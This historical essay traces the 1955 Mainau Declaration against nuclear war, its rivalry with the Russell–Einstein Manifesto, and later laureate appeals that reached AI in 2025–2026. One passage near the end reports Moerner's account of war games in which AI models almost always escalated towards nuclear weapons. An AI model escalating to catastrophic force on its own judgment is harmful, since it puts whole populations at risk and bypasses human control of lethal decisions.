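# The 1955 Mainau Declaration as a model for scientists' warnings about AI

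## What the 1955 declaration said and how it was made

The Mainau Declaration was a public appeal against nuclear war. Eighteen Nobel laureates issued it on 15 July 1955 from Mainau, an island in Lake Constance in southern Germany, and within about a year 52 had signed it. Its main organisers were the chemist Otto Hahn, who had discovered nuclear fission with Fritz Strassmann in 1938, and the physicist Max Born. Laureates issued further Mainau declarations on climate change in 2015 and on nuclear weapons in 2024. Because the 1955 signatories were warning about a technology that came out of scientific research, their appeal is a possible model for scientists who warn about artificial intelligence.

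In 1952 the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb with 500 times the explosive power of the Nagasaki bomb, according to *Science's appeal against war*, a short history by the Max Planck Society, whose president in 1955 was Hahn. By 1955 the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs too. West Germany had signed the Paris Treaties in October 1954. When they came into force in May 1955, it joined NATO, the Western military alliance, and prepared to rebuild an army. The laureates were near Mainau for the Lindau Meetings, yearly gatherings of Nobel laureates in the town of Lindau. Two local doctors, Franz Karl Hein and Gustav Parade, had started the Meetings in 1951 to end the isolation of German science. The Meetings' patron was Count Lennart Bernadotte, a member of the Swedish royal family who lived on Mainau. The Meetings rotated between medicine, chemistry and physics, and 1955 was a chemistry year,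 according to a history published by the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings.

### The argument

The English text runs to about 260 words. The signatories introduced themselves as scientists of different countries, creeds and political persuasions, "bound together only by the Nobel Prize". They had believed that science was a path to a happier life, and now saw it "giving mankind the means to destroy itself". They warned mainly of radioactive fallout, which could wipe out whole peoples if the great powers used all the weapons then feasible. They added, "Neutrals may die thus as well as belligerents."

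The laureates then took up deterrence, which means preventing war through fear of the other side's weapons. They conceded that fear of the bomb might be keeping the peace at that moment, but called it a delusion to believe that it could do so for long. This is a claim about how risk adds up over time. If, hypothetically, the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through fifty years without one would be 0.99 to the fiftieth power, or about 61 per cent. The laureates gave no estimate. They supported their claim only by remarking that fear and tension have often led to wars, which is true but doesn't show how often fear has prevented them.

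The laureates also thought it a delusion that states could keep fighting small wars with ordinary weapons and hold larger weapons in reserve. They wrote, "In extreme danger no nation will deny itself the use of any weapon" that technology can produce. A small war could grow until one side faced ruin, and that side would then use whatever weapons it had or could build.

The conclusion depends on this premise. If it is right, a ban on nuclear weapons would not be enough, since a country close to defeat could make them again. War would have to end, so the laureates concluded that every nation must give up force, even as a last resort. They wrote that nations unwilling to do so "will cease to exist."

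The premise that no nation in extreme danger will forgo any weapon is too strong. Germany held large stocks of nerve gas in 1945 and did not use them on the battlefield, even as it lost the war. A weaker version, that a nation in extreme danger might well use any weapon, is easier to defend and still alarming, but it doesn't imply that renouncing force is the only solution. Nations might instead make war less likely or less destructive through limits on weapons, inspections, or agreements between the powers, none of which the laureates considered.

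The declaration also says little about what anyone should do. It proposes no treaty and no next step, such as a conference or a committee, and it names no government. The signatories made no promise about their own conduct, such as refusing weapons work, although Born, Hahn and the physicist Werner Heisenberg made that kind of promise two years later in the Göttingen Declaration. Hahn had been more specific in a radio talk in February 1955, when he called for "truly international control over the development of nuclear weapons" and hoped that scientists could bring the leaders of East and West to a negotiating table. Neither idea appears in the July text.

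### From the Cobalt 60 broadcast to the final draft

The historian Horst Kant gives the fullest account of how the declaration came about in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (2002), a pair of papers. The second draws mainly on Hahn's letters and diaries. In November 1953 Hahn still thought appeals were useless. He wrote to a correspondent that neither the American nor the Russian people wanted war, and that politics was evidently stronger than any protest. By January 1955 he had changed his mind. His diary for that month mentions the uncertain state of the world and the letters he kept receiving from people who asked why scientists were silent about the danger of atomic war. He decided to write an article on cobalt 60, a radioactive isotope that has peaceful uses but could also make a hydrogen bomb far more deadly if its builders encased the bomb in cobalt.

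On 1 February Born wrote to Hahn that he had been corresponding with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had recently spoken on the BBC about the hydrogen bomb. Born had suggested to Russell that leading scientists, perhaps all of them Nobel laureates, should publish a warning. He expected Hahn to object that politicians could not be influenced, but wrote that scientists could not just stand by while others prepared the end of civilisation with forces that physics had supplied. Hahn replied that he shared the worry but did not want to stand out from the others. He said that at his age, and with the Max Planck Society to run, he could not also take on what was more or less a political role.

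Hahn was drawn into politics anyway. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had asked Heisenberg to postpone a radio talk on atomic energy until after the Paris Treaties. On 30 January, Hinrich Kopf, the Social Democratic premier of Lower Saxony, visited Hahn at home and asked whether German researchers were still free to say what they thought. Kopf suspected that Adenauer wanted to keep the public uninformed about atomic war because he favoured rearmament. Hahn doubted this and supposed that Heisenberg's talk concerned plans for a German reactor. But he offered Kopf his cobalt article as evidence that scientists felt free to speak, and within days the Northwest German radio asked to record it. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist close to both Hahn and Heisenberg, feared that broadcasting the article would cause panic, but Hahn thought it better to inform people.

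The station broadcast "Cobalt 60: danger or blessing for mankind?" on the evening of 13 February. Stations in Denmark, Norway and Austria carried it at the same time, and the BBC asked for an English version the next day. Hahn warned that a mentally ill or power-obsessed dictator could doom the civilised world, including his own country, to death by radiation. He said a war with such bombs would no longer have winners and losers. He added that Germany had no intention of making atomic weapons but wished to share in the peaceful uses of fission. Born wrote to Hahn that same evening, agreeing with everything. He thought the joint appeal Hahn had mentioned should now go ahead, as a "mass attack" by many leading physicists, chemists and physiologists.

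Hahn had to decide who should issue the appeal. He noted that the response to his talk was strongest on the left, and that even the East German premier Otto Grotewohl had cited it in one of his peace appeals. In the West Germany of the 1950s, a suspicion of communist sympathies could ruin a public cause, so Hahn kept away from Russell's initiative, which became the Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 9 July 1955, and from the World Federation of Scientific Workers, led by the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. After talks with Born, Heisenberg, Weizsäcker and others, he settled on the Lindau Meetings. He hoped that limiting the appeal to laureates in the sciences would give it more political weight and protect it against communist influence. The organisers left Joliot-Curie and the British physicist Cecil Powell, both laureates, out of the first round. In March Hahn won Bernadotte's support,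 and the two agreed that a "Mainau manifesto" would make a stronger impression than a Lindau one.

Born wrote the first draft, and Weizsäcker wrote the final version after discussions with Born, Hahn and Heisenberg. Hahn liked Weizsäcker's suggestions best. He thought parts of Heisenberg's proposal went too far and that a version by Otto Benecke, an administrator at the Max Planck Society, was perhaps too popular in style. Weizsäcker asked that nobody mention him in connection with the project, because otherwise he would hardly have the peace to do his own work. He could not have signed the declaration in any case, because he had no Nobel Prize.

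Weizsäcker told Born in May that the laureates might discuss the text at Lindau, but that the organisers had to be fairly determined to publish essentially what they had brought, because in his experience large groups could not compose a well-thought-out text. Hahn and Born had also been writing to colleagues abroad. Hideki Yukawa of Japan accepted enthusiastically, while Niels Bohr of Denmark and the Finnish chemist Artturi Virtanen declined. On 11 July, the first day of the meeting, Hahn held long talks with the laureates present and noted that Fritz Lipmann, a biochemist from Boston, also gave way in the end.

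This procedure probably explains some of the text's vagueness. The organisers needed a statement that laureates of different political views could accept within a few days and without amendments, and Hahn was anxious to stay out of party politics. Any concrete demand would have given someone a reason to refuse. This explanation is an inference, though, and the letters Kant quotes contain no discussion of whether to include a treaty or a pledge.

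Other accounts credit different people. An exhibit on Google Arts & Culture traces the declaration to the 1954 Lindau Meeting, where Albert Schweitzer, the doctor and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, was a guest. According to the exhibit, his presence inspired Heisenberg, who prompted the organisers to invite all laureates with a background in nuclear research to the 1955 meeting, where they drafted the appeal together. Google Arts & Culture's *History of the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings* attributes the idea of those invitations to Schweitzer himself. Heisenberg gave the story some support when he later said that Schweitzer's presence had been the occasion "to rethink the humanitarian side of science". The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Albert Schweitzer in Lindau* includes this remark and credits both Heisenberg and Hahn with leading the effort.

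The letters of 1955 fit this version badly. They show Born proposing a statement by laureates in February, Hahn arranging the venue in March, and a text that was ready before anyone arrived. Most of those who signed at Lindau were chemists or medical scientists from other fields, so the guest list doesn't look like a gathering of nuclear researchers either. Schweitzer may well have influenced Heisenberg's thinking, but so may the Protestant church leaders whom Heisenberg, Hahn and Weizsäcker met in June 1954 to talk about the dangers of atomic war. Kant's evidence is also skewed, since Hahn's papers naturally show most about Hahn. Even so, these letters and notes were written at the time, and they show Born playing a larger part than he does in the popular accounts.

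### Who signed

The typed English original is among Hahn's papers. Archivportal-D's catalogue entry, *Mainauer Kundgebung (Mainau Statement)*, lists sixteen signatures on it, all from laureates who were at Lindau. Arthur Compton and Yukawa gave their support without attending, which brought the number of supporting laureates to eighteen.

| Prize | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Chemistry (10) | Kurt Alder, Adolf Butenandt, Otto Hahn, Richard Kuhn, Hermann Staudinger (Germany); Hans von Euler-Chelpin (Sweden); George de Hevesy (Hungary and Sweden); Leopold Ruzicka (Switzerland); Frederick Soddy (Britain); Wendell Stanley (United States) |
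| Physics (4) | Max Born, Werner Heisenberg (Germany); Arthur Compton (United States); Hideki Yukawa (Japan) |
| Medicine (4) | Gerhard Domagk (Germany); Fritz Lipmann, Hermann Muller (United States); Paul Müller (Switzerland) |

Some of the eighteen signatories knew the subject from their own work. Hahn, Soddy and Hevesy had worked on radioactivity, Compton had run a laboratory in the American bomb project, and Muller had won his prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations. But Domagk's prize was for an antibacterial drug, and Paul Müller's was for discovering that DDT kills insects. As they wrote themselves, the Nobel Prize was what they had in common. The Mainau Declaration was in this sense a laureate declaration, an appeal whose authority rests on its signatories' Nobel Prizes.

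Eight of the eighteen were German, although Hahn had held back from inviting more German laureates so that German names would not predominate. The organisers then sent the text to the other science laureates. Kant writes that there were 51 signatures a year later, but the best-supported number is 52, which is the number of names on the list he prints and the figure the Max Planck Society gives. He also counts the British physicists John Cockcroft and Patrick Blackett among the signatories, but neither is on his list. The list includes Joliot-Curie and Powell, whom the organisers had at first avoided. It also includes two winners of the literature prize, Russell and the Finnish novelist Frans Sillanpää, although the text opens by calling its signatories scientists.

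Several of the first signatories had wartime records that are hard to reconcile with an appeal for peace. Heisenberg was the leading theorist of the German uranium project, which the army ran from September 1939. In a secret report that December, he explained how uranium could produce energy and added that enriching it in the isotope uranium-235 was the only way to make explosives several powers of ten stronger than any then known. Historians disagree sharply about his intentions. Thomas Powers portrayed him as a man who resisted the bomb from within, and Paul Lawrence Rose as a liar who did not understand the bomb. Kant takes a position between theirs, arguing that Heisenberg saw that a bomb was possible in principle but never worked it out properly and was more interested in a reactor. Hahn's institute in Berlin belonged to the same project. Most of its work for the project was secret,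 though Hahn described it after the war as purely scientific. He was a prisoner in England when he heard about Hiroshima, and he thanked God that the Germans had not built the bomb.

Kuhn had worked on chemical weapons. His laboratory in Heidelberg discovered the nerve agent soman in 1944.

The Nobel Prize historian Nils Hansson (2026) writes in *Gamla nazistnätverk banade väg för Nobelmötet* ("Old Nazi networks paved the way for the Nobel meeting") that von Euler-Chelpin, a German-born chemist in Stockholm, was active in pro-Nazi associations during the war and had direct contact with Hermann Göring. The subject became public in the summer of 2026, when *Der Spiegel* questioned the Lindau organisers. In a statement of 30 June, the council of the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings (2026) replied that von Euler-Chelpin had played no active role in establishing the Meetings, though he had supported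 their early development through his contacts. The council did not discuss what he did in the war, but promised to commission research into individual laureates who took part in the early years. According to the Meetings' own history, the founders moved the first meeting from 1950 to 1951 on the advice of Butenandt and von Euler-Chelpin, which suggests that his role was a little larger than the council allowed.

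The German physicists also had a professional interest in looking peaceful. The Allies had banned most applied nuclear research in occupied Germany, including work on reactors, and restrictions lasted until 1955. Heisenberg and Weizsäcker had been trying for years to loosen them, with Hahn's support. Kant argues that by 1954 or 1955 these scientists had realised that a clear public stand against nuclear weapons would help them resume their research. Hahn's broadcast, which mentioned sharing in the peaceful uses of fission, fits that reading. The declaration fits it less well, because it says nothing about reactors or peaceful atomic energy. Nor could this motive explain why Lipmann, Muller and Yukawa signed, since they had no German research programme to protect. It may have made the organisers more willing to speak out, but Hahn had feared the bomb since before the campaign to lift the ban,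 and he could easily have had both motives.

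## How it differed from the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, and what each achieved

Bertrand Russell released the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, an appeal against nuclear war, in London on 9 July 1955, six days before the Mainau Declaration. Its eleven signatories included Albert Einstein, who had died in April. Max Born helped to start both appeals. The organisers of each wanted to be politically neutral, so that neither side in the Cold War could dismiss the warning as propaganda for the other. To that end, Russell looked for signatories from both camps, including Communists, while Otto Hahn tried to keep Communists off the Mainau list.

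### How one idea became two appeals

Russell gave a talk called "Man's Peril" on BBC radio on 23 December 1954. More than six million people heard it, according to McMaster University, which holds his papers. Nickerson (2013), in *Taking a Stand*, reconstructs what followed from Russell's letters. In a letter of 21 January, Born proposed a statement by Nobel laureates. He thought the talk was only a general warning and that physicists needed to make "more positive suggestions". Russell was planning at the time to have neutral governments invite both blocs to negotiate.

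Russell dropped it after hearing from more scientists, including the Communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. He came to think that a warning would carry more weight if its signers disagreed about politics. He told Joliot-Curie that he was an anti-Communist, and that this was exactly why he wanted to work with a Communist. He also believed that scientists were unusually good at setting their sympathies aside.

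Born soon told Russell he was too ill to organise anything. In March he wrote again to say he had won Hahn's help and to propose coordinating the two efforts. Russell answered neither this letter nor the next, in which Born explained that he and Hahn would approach only non-Communist scholars from the West. Born said the physicist Leopold Infeld had advised this. Infeld himself signed Russell's text, and McMaster University's *Einstein's Approval of the Manifesto* calls his endorsement crucial because he lived in Communist Poland.

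Russell also asked Hahn to sign. Hahn replied on 23 April that the two texts were very similar, but that appearing beside the Communists on Russell's list would harm what he and Born were planning. According to Kant, when the newspapers printed the manifesto in July, Hahn noted that its content was roughly the same as that of his own appeal and that he had refused to sign because of its one-sided left-wing slant. Born signed both. He told Hahn that Russell and Einstein would take a refusal very badly, and that Russell could safely see the Mainau draft, provided Russell did not show it to Cecil Powell and the other left-wing members of his group. Russell then mistakenly left Born's name off the manifesto and had to apologise.

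Hahn's complaint makes more sense as a criticism of the manifesto's list of signatories than of its text, in which Russell took care to favour neither side. Nickerson counts Joliot-Curie and Powell as Communists, and few of the other signatories were close to Western governments. Hermann Muller, a signatory, raised this problem in August. When Russell asked him to help recruit Americans for a conference, he replied that it would need people like Arthur Compton, whom the leading Western powers trusted. Compton had signed the Mainau Declaration but not the manifesto.

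### What the texts asked for

The two appeals share a central argument, but the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) is more than four times as long and contains more practical proposals.

| | Russell–Einstein Manifesto | Mainau Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Just under 1,200 words | About 260 words |
| Signatories speak as | Human beings | Scientists with Nobel Prizes |
| Addressees | Scientists, the public and the world's governments | All nations |
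| Main demand | Governments should admit publicly that a world war cannot serve their purposes, and settle disputes peacefully | Nations should give up force, even as a last resort |
| Agreements on weapons | A useful first step | No position |
| Next step | A conference of scientists | None |

Russell, like the laureates at Mainau, thought a ban on nuclear weapons would not survive the outbreak of war, but he still wanted one as part of a general reduction of armaments. Any agreement between East and West would lower tension, and if each side believed the other had kept its word, both would worry less about a surprise attack. This is a better argument than the one in the Mainau Declaration, since it leaves governments something useful to do even if they can't abolish war.

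Russell also gave more evidence. He mentioned the Japanese fishermen harmed by fallout from an American test at Bikini, and the possibility of a bomb 2,500 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He was more careful about uncertainty too. He wrote that no expert would say the worst results were certain, only that they were possible and that nobody could rule them out.

The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn pointed out a weakness in Russell's resolution when he declined to sign it. Eisenhower, Stalin and Stalin's successors had all declared that they hated war, so any of their governments could accept the resolution without changing its policy. The Mainau demand had the opposite problem, since a government that accepted it would have had no use for an army.

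The most important difference was that the Russell–Einstein Manifesto called for a conference. Joliot-Curie had insisted on this, and Russell was not keen at first. The call answered Born's request for positive suggestions, though Born and Hahn had left Joliot-Curie out of their own first round.

### Who signed which appeal

Born, Muller and Hideki Yukawa were among the first signatories of both appeals. Within about a year, the overlap had grown to include all eight living laureates who had signed the manifesto. The 52 names that Kant prints for the Mainau Declaration include all of them: Born, Muller, Yukawa, Percy Bridgman, Joliot-Curie, Linus Pauling, Powell and Russell himself. The manifesto's only other signatories were Einstein, who had died, and Infeld and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who did not have Nobel Prizes at the time. By 1956 Hahn was even trying to invite Joliot-Curie to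 Lindau.

Russell had less success with people who were wary of him. Only five of the fifteen people he first proposed to Einstein signed. Niels Bohr asked what new information a declaration could contain, since the dangers were common knowledge. The physiologist Edgar Adrian and the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha wanted to remain impartial while they were involved in studies of nuclear testing. Wolfgang Pauli doubted that enough physicists would agree. The American chemist Harold Urey disliked Communists who lived in democracies, and said the names on the list reminded him of Benedict Arnold, the American general who changed sides in the War of Independence.

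Six of the ten who did not sign the Russell–Einstein Manifesto were Nobel laureates, and four of them (Adrian, Hahn, Pauli and Urey) signed the Mainau Declaration. This is some evidence that Hahn's approach worked, because it won over people whom Russell could not persuade. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Adrian and Pauli had not objected to the Communists in the letters Nickerson quotes, and the reasons they gave would have applied equally to the Mainau Declaration. They may have found it easier to sign a short text that many colleagues had already signed.

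Hahn's approach also had a drawback. Only science laureates could sign, and no living Soviet scientist had a Nobel Prize in July 1955, so the rule excluded the whole Soviet Union. Of the 52 eventual signatories, only Gustav Hertz, in the East German city of Leipzig, lived in a Communist country. Russell also got only one signatory from the Eastern bloc, Infeld, after the Soviet physicist he had proposed, Dmitri Skobeltsyn, did not sign. But Russell's rules allowed Soviet scientists to take part, and Skobeltsyn came to the conference two years later.

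### Reception and the Pugwash Conferences

Russell launched the manifesto at a press conference in London and drew attention to Einstein's signature. He had learned on a flight to Paris that Einstein had died, and found Einstein's letter agreeing to sign when he reached his hotel. Major newspapers around the world printed the text. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, some reactions were hostile, including those of scientists who had declined to sign. Urey told the *New York Times* that the effort was futile.

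The Mainau Declaration attracted little attention. Kant suggests that Russell had prepared his press campaign better, while Hahn's group expected their text to spread without one. By the autumn they had still not sent it to all the laureates they hoped would sign. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest der Physiker*, a study of the Göttingen Declaration, adds that the subject was no longer news after the manifesto. In April, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had warned Hahn that the Lindau appeal might come too late after several similar ones. Lorenz finds that the organisers received some sympathetic letters but that the declaration had no political consequences. In September a meeting of the German physical societies passed a resolution welcoming both appeals, but this had no visible effect either.

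The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France met in Geneva the week after the laureates met at Mainau, and relations between the blocs improved for a time. The governments had agreed to meet before either appeal came out, so the timing is not evidence that either appeal influenced the leaders.

The manifesto had one easily traced result, the Pugwash Conferences, at which scientists discuss arms control. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, read the manifesto and wrote to Russell on 13 July, offering to pay for the first conference. The organisers planned to hold it in India, but the Suez crisis of 1956 prevented this. They accepted Eaton's money and met in July 1957 in his birthplace, the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. Of the 64 people they invited, 22 came, from ten countries including the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They met without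 the press and spoke for themselves, not for their governments. The conferences have continued ever since, and the Pugwash organisation and Rotblat won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) credits the manifesto with leading directly to the first conference, and the sequence of events supports this. But a similar conference might have happened without the manifesto. Rotblat recalled in Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash* that he and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch had begun preparing a conference with Soviet scientists soon after Stalin's death in 1953, and had an agenda by 1955. He still credited Russell with starting the movement. Russell's fame attracted funding from Eaton, and the organisers had struggled to find money elsewhere.

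The conferences' achievements are much harder to establish. In Neuneck and Schaaf's collection *Zur Geschichte der Pugwash-Bewegung in Deutschland* ("On the history of the Pugwash movement in Germany", 2007), the historian Ulrike Wunderle writes that scientists were meant to discuss security problems with colleagues from the other bloc, then take the ideas home to the public or to the governments they advised. Nickerson believes this work helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, though she calls the gains modest compared with the founders' hopes.

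Other writers were less sure. John Reuss, reviewing Rotblat's history of the first ten years in 1969, asked what part Pugwash had played in the test ban, and whether Eaton's sponsorship explained what he called its "political impotence". The privacy that let participants speak freely also left historians with few records, and the participants' memories don't always agree. Many of them advised governments or worked for semi-official academies, which made them less independent than Russell had hoped but probably more useful, since an idea from Pugwash could reach a minister. Pugwash gave scientists from both blocs a regular place to talk. Its effect on the treaties is plausible but unproven, because governments had other reasons to sign, including public alarm about fallout and fear after the Cuban missile crisis.

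### The Göttingen Declaration as a test case

The manifesto may have done better than the Mainau Declaration mainly because of Einstein's name and Russell's talent for publicity. The Göttingen Declaration of 12 April 1957 is a more useful comparison because much the same people produced it. Weizsäcker was again the main author, and Born, Hahn and Werner Heisenberg signed again, with fifteen other West German scientists.

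The Göttingen declaration began as a private protest. In November 1956, after press reports that the government might equip the new army with nuclear weapons, a group of physicists, most of whom advised it on atomic research, wrote to the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, and threatened to go public. Strauss met them in January and told them that he wanted European nuclear weapons, not German ones, and they agreed to keep quiet for the time being. Then on 5 April Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told journalists that tactical nuclear weapons were "nothing more than a further development of artillery". Lorenz shows that Heisenberg and Weizsäcker had been thinking about a public statement since the previous summer. Weizsäcker later admitted that he smiled at the news, because now he would get his declaration. Hahn seems to have released it on a Friday so that people would read it over the weekend,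 before the government could reply.

The eighteen asked for much less than the laureates at Mainau had. They wrote that a small country like West Germany would protect itself best by expressly giving up nuclear weapons of every kind. Each refused to help make, test or use such weapons, though they would support peaceful atomic energy. They did not ask the great powers to disarm or stop testing, and they sided with the West, declaring their support for its freedom against communism. Fritz Strassmann told Hahn, his former co-worker, that he could sign the personal refusal without hesitation but would have preferred to cut the political phrases.

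Strauss accused the scientists of helping the Communists. Adenauer invited a delegation to his office on 17 April, spent hours with five of them and agreed on a joint communiqué. That evening he complained to the federal president about the "uprising of the atomic scientists". The opposition, trade unions and churches took up the issue. According to the University of Göttingen's *The "Göttingen Manifesto"*, the declaration drew a worldwide response and was a forerunner of the national movement against nuclear arms that followed in 1958.

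Lorenz attributes the difference from 1955 to a realistic demand, a specific addressee, good timing, the standing of the signatories and the absence of a competing manifesto. These all changed together, so the comparison can't show how much each mattered, but two less successful appeals help a little. The German physical societies' resolution of 1955 came from similarly respectable people, but it was general and named no government. In March 1957 the Peace Committee of the Federal Republic of Germany attacked the same plans for the army as the eighteen did four weeks later, and the press ignored it, probably because of the committee's Communist leanings. Hahn's caution about Communists was reasonable, but avoiding them was not enough to make an appeal effective. The scientists also needed a decision that a particular government was about to take, and in 1957 that government faced an election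 in five months.

The Göttingen Declaration changed the debate more than policy. Adenauer's party and its Bavarian ally won 50.2 per cent of the vote in September, and by July 1958 Born thought the fight against nuclear arms for the West German army looked lost. Adenauer had already promised in 1954 not to manufacture nuclear weapons on West German soil, although anniversary tributes often credit the eighteen signatories with the fact that the country has none of its own. Their personal refusal mainly made their sincerity harder to doubt, and it had limited practical force because the army could train with American weapons without German physicists.

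The group did not stay together for long. Its members kept quiet before the election to avoid taking sides, and some later withdrew because they thought their work in nuclear research required neutrality. In May 1958 Weizsäcker published an article, "Living with the bomb". He had studied American strategy on a visit to the United States and concluded that mutual deterrence was the only workable arrangement for the time being. Hahn thought Weizsäcker had given way a little. The physicist Max von Laue, another of the eighteen, wanted to stop Weizsäcker from speaking for the group, but Hahn would not agree. In 1959 Born, Hahn, Laue and Weizsäcker used the Lindau Meeting to start the Federation of German Scientists, which later served as the West German branch of Pugwash.

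## How later laureate declarations used the precedent and came to AI

Laureates at Lindau issued a second Mainau declaration in 2015, sixty years after the first. It and several later appeals invoked an earlier text, meaning that they named it as a precedent rather than merely resembling it. Signatories who invoke an old appeal can borrow its wording, its setting and some of its prestige, and they imply that the new danger is like the old one. Historians have found no political effect of the 1955 Mainau Declaration, so later signatories could not point to it as a success.

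| Declaration | Subject | Earlier appeals named or quoted | Laureates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainau, July 2015 | Climate change | Mainau 1955 | 36 at first, later 76 |
| Mainau, July 2024 | Nuclear weapons | Mainau 1955 | 30 at first, 104 by late September |
| Chicago, July 2025 | Nuclear weapons, with a paragraph on AI | Mainau 1955 and 2024, Russell–Einstein | About 20 attended, and 129 supported its recommendations a year later |
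| Rome, July 2026 | AI and nuclear weapons | Russell–Einstein | More than a dozen signed on the day |

### The Mainau declarations of 2015 and 2024

The 2015 laureates recalled that "a similar gathering" on Mainau had issued a warning nearly sixty years before, and wrote that the world now faced "another threat of comparable magnitude" in climate change. They gave no argument for the comparison, though it needed one because warming does its damage over decades, while a nuclear war could be over in a day.

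The laureates who signed the 2015 Mainau Declaration on climate change were more careful about their own authority than the signatories of 1955. They wrote that they were not experts on climate change but scientists who understood how science works. They vouched for the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that summarises climate research for governments, so readers who doubted the laureates could check the report.

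The laureates also asked for action at the United Nations climate conference in Paris that December. The French president received the declaration during the conference, according to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Mainau Declaration 2024 on Nuclear Weapons* (2024). Similar timing had helped the Göttingen scientists in 1957. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement, but they had been negotiating it since 2011, so its adoption is not evidence that the laureates changed anything.

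In 2024 the physicists David Gross and Brian Schmidt initiated a new declaration, which returned to the subject of nuclear weapons. Thirty laureates in physics and chemistry signed it on 5 July, including eleven of the first 36 signatories of the 2015 declaration. Over the next twelve weeks 74 more laureates signed, including winners of the prizes for medicine, economics, literature and peace.

The 2024 signatories began with the 1955 appeal, described themselves in almost the same words as its signatories had, and ended with the same warning that unwilling nations "will cease to exist". But they replaced the 1955 demand that nations be willing to give up force, even as a last resort, with a demand that they be willing to ensure nuclear weapons are never used again, which does not require disbanding armies.

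They also dropped the old premise that a nation in extreme danger will use any weapon, without answering it. If that premise is right, a promise never to use nuclear weapons would fail in a major war, when it was needed. As with Russell's resolution, a nuclear-armed government can accept the demand without changing its policy by arguing that its weapons exist to prevent nuclear war.

The signatories also made a factual error when they wrote that the number of countries with nuclear weapons, like the number of warheads, had increased tenfold since 1955. The number of countries rose from three in 1955 to nine in 2024.

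### From Chicago back to Lindau

Gross and Schmidt wanted to follow the 2024 declaration with something more detailed. According to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), they came up with the idea for the meeting of about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts at the University of Chicago from 14 to 16 July 2025. The Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) named the Mainau appeals of 1955 and 2024 in its declaration and added that laureates and policy experts "must now speak together". On the assembly's website, the organisers described the laureates as a "stand-in for the world's collective conscience", and the experts were there to help turn that conscience into policy.

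One passage follows the 1955 text closely without quoting it. Like the laureates at Mainau, and in very similar words, the participants wrote that they did "not deny" that fear of nuclear war had helped to keep some stability. They then called permanent reliance on fear a "reckless gamble" and predicted that humanity's luck would run out. Most of the rest was new. They asked governments to bring the treaty banning nuclear tests into force, hold back on missile defence, keep nuclear weapons out of space and set up more secure lines of communication for crises.

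AI entered the series in one paragraph of this list. Because AI makes mistakes, the participants asked nuclear-armed states to keep meaningful human control over nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and order launches, and to allow more time for judging whether information is reliable. They also proposed a "two-person rule" because humans make mistakes too. At least two people would take part in any decision to use nuclear force, which an American president can now order alone.

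Concrete demands like these let readers check whether an appeal has worked. The assembly had asked Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear arsenals, and to respect its limits in the meantime. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. When Gross, Schmidt and the chemist W. E. Moerner presented the Chicago recommendations at Lindau on 1 July, they were still asking for those negotiations to begin.

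In its press release, the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings placed this appeal in a tradition going back to 1955 and took the headline from a calculation by Gross. He put the probability of nuclear war at about 2 per cent a year, twice the level at the end of the twentieth century, and concluded that "the half-life of civilization is 34 years". The arithmetic is correct. At a constant risk of 2 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for *n* years is 0.98^*n*, which falls to one half when *n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.98, or about 34.3 years. At 1 per cent, the half-life would be 69 years.

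The 2 per cent is Gross's estimate, and the result depends entirely on it. He pointed to the collapse of arms control treaties, China's growing arsenal, and British and French plans to expand theirs. These are good reasons to think the risk has risen, but they don't show that it is 2 per cent. The historical record doesn't settle the figure either. The chance of avoiding nuclear war from 1955 to 2026 would have been about 49 per cent at a yearly risk of 1 per cent and 24 per cent at 2 per cent, so the absence of war would not be very surprising in either case. Gross also treated any nuclear war as the end of civilisation, although a war between two smaller powers might not be.

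The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same. If it started at 2 per cent a year and fell by a twentieth of its value every year, the chance of never having a nuclear war would be about 67 per cent. The possibility that the risk could keep falling is the best argument for the Chicago recommendations, most of which would lower the risk without removing the weapons. The laureates of 1955 overlooked this possibility when they argued that fear could not keep the peace for long.

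Gross was less convincing on game theory. He argued that mutually assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, has no stable outcome with three or more powers. But at least three states have had nuclear weapons since 1952. He may have meant three powers with arsenals of similar size, which would be a newer situation.

Moerner mentioned war games between AI systems in which the models had almost always escalated towards nuclear weapons, and asked who would be accountable if a system made a mistake. Such games support his demand that at least two humans take part in any nuclear decision, because the models in them decide for themselves. The games are weaker evidence about models that only sort information for human commanders.

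### The Rome Declaration

Two weeks later, from 14 to 16 July 2026, more than 200 people met at Castel Gandolfo, the Pope's summer residence, and then at Rome's city hall for the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War. The press release from Lindau had announced this as the next meeting of the Chicago assembly, and it was in effect that assembly's successor, with a new name and many more kinds of guest. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which won the Peace Prize in 1985, says in *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026) that it and the Chicago assembly jointly initiated the Rome assembly. Pugwash was an organising partner of both the Chicago and Rome assemblies.

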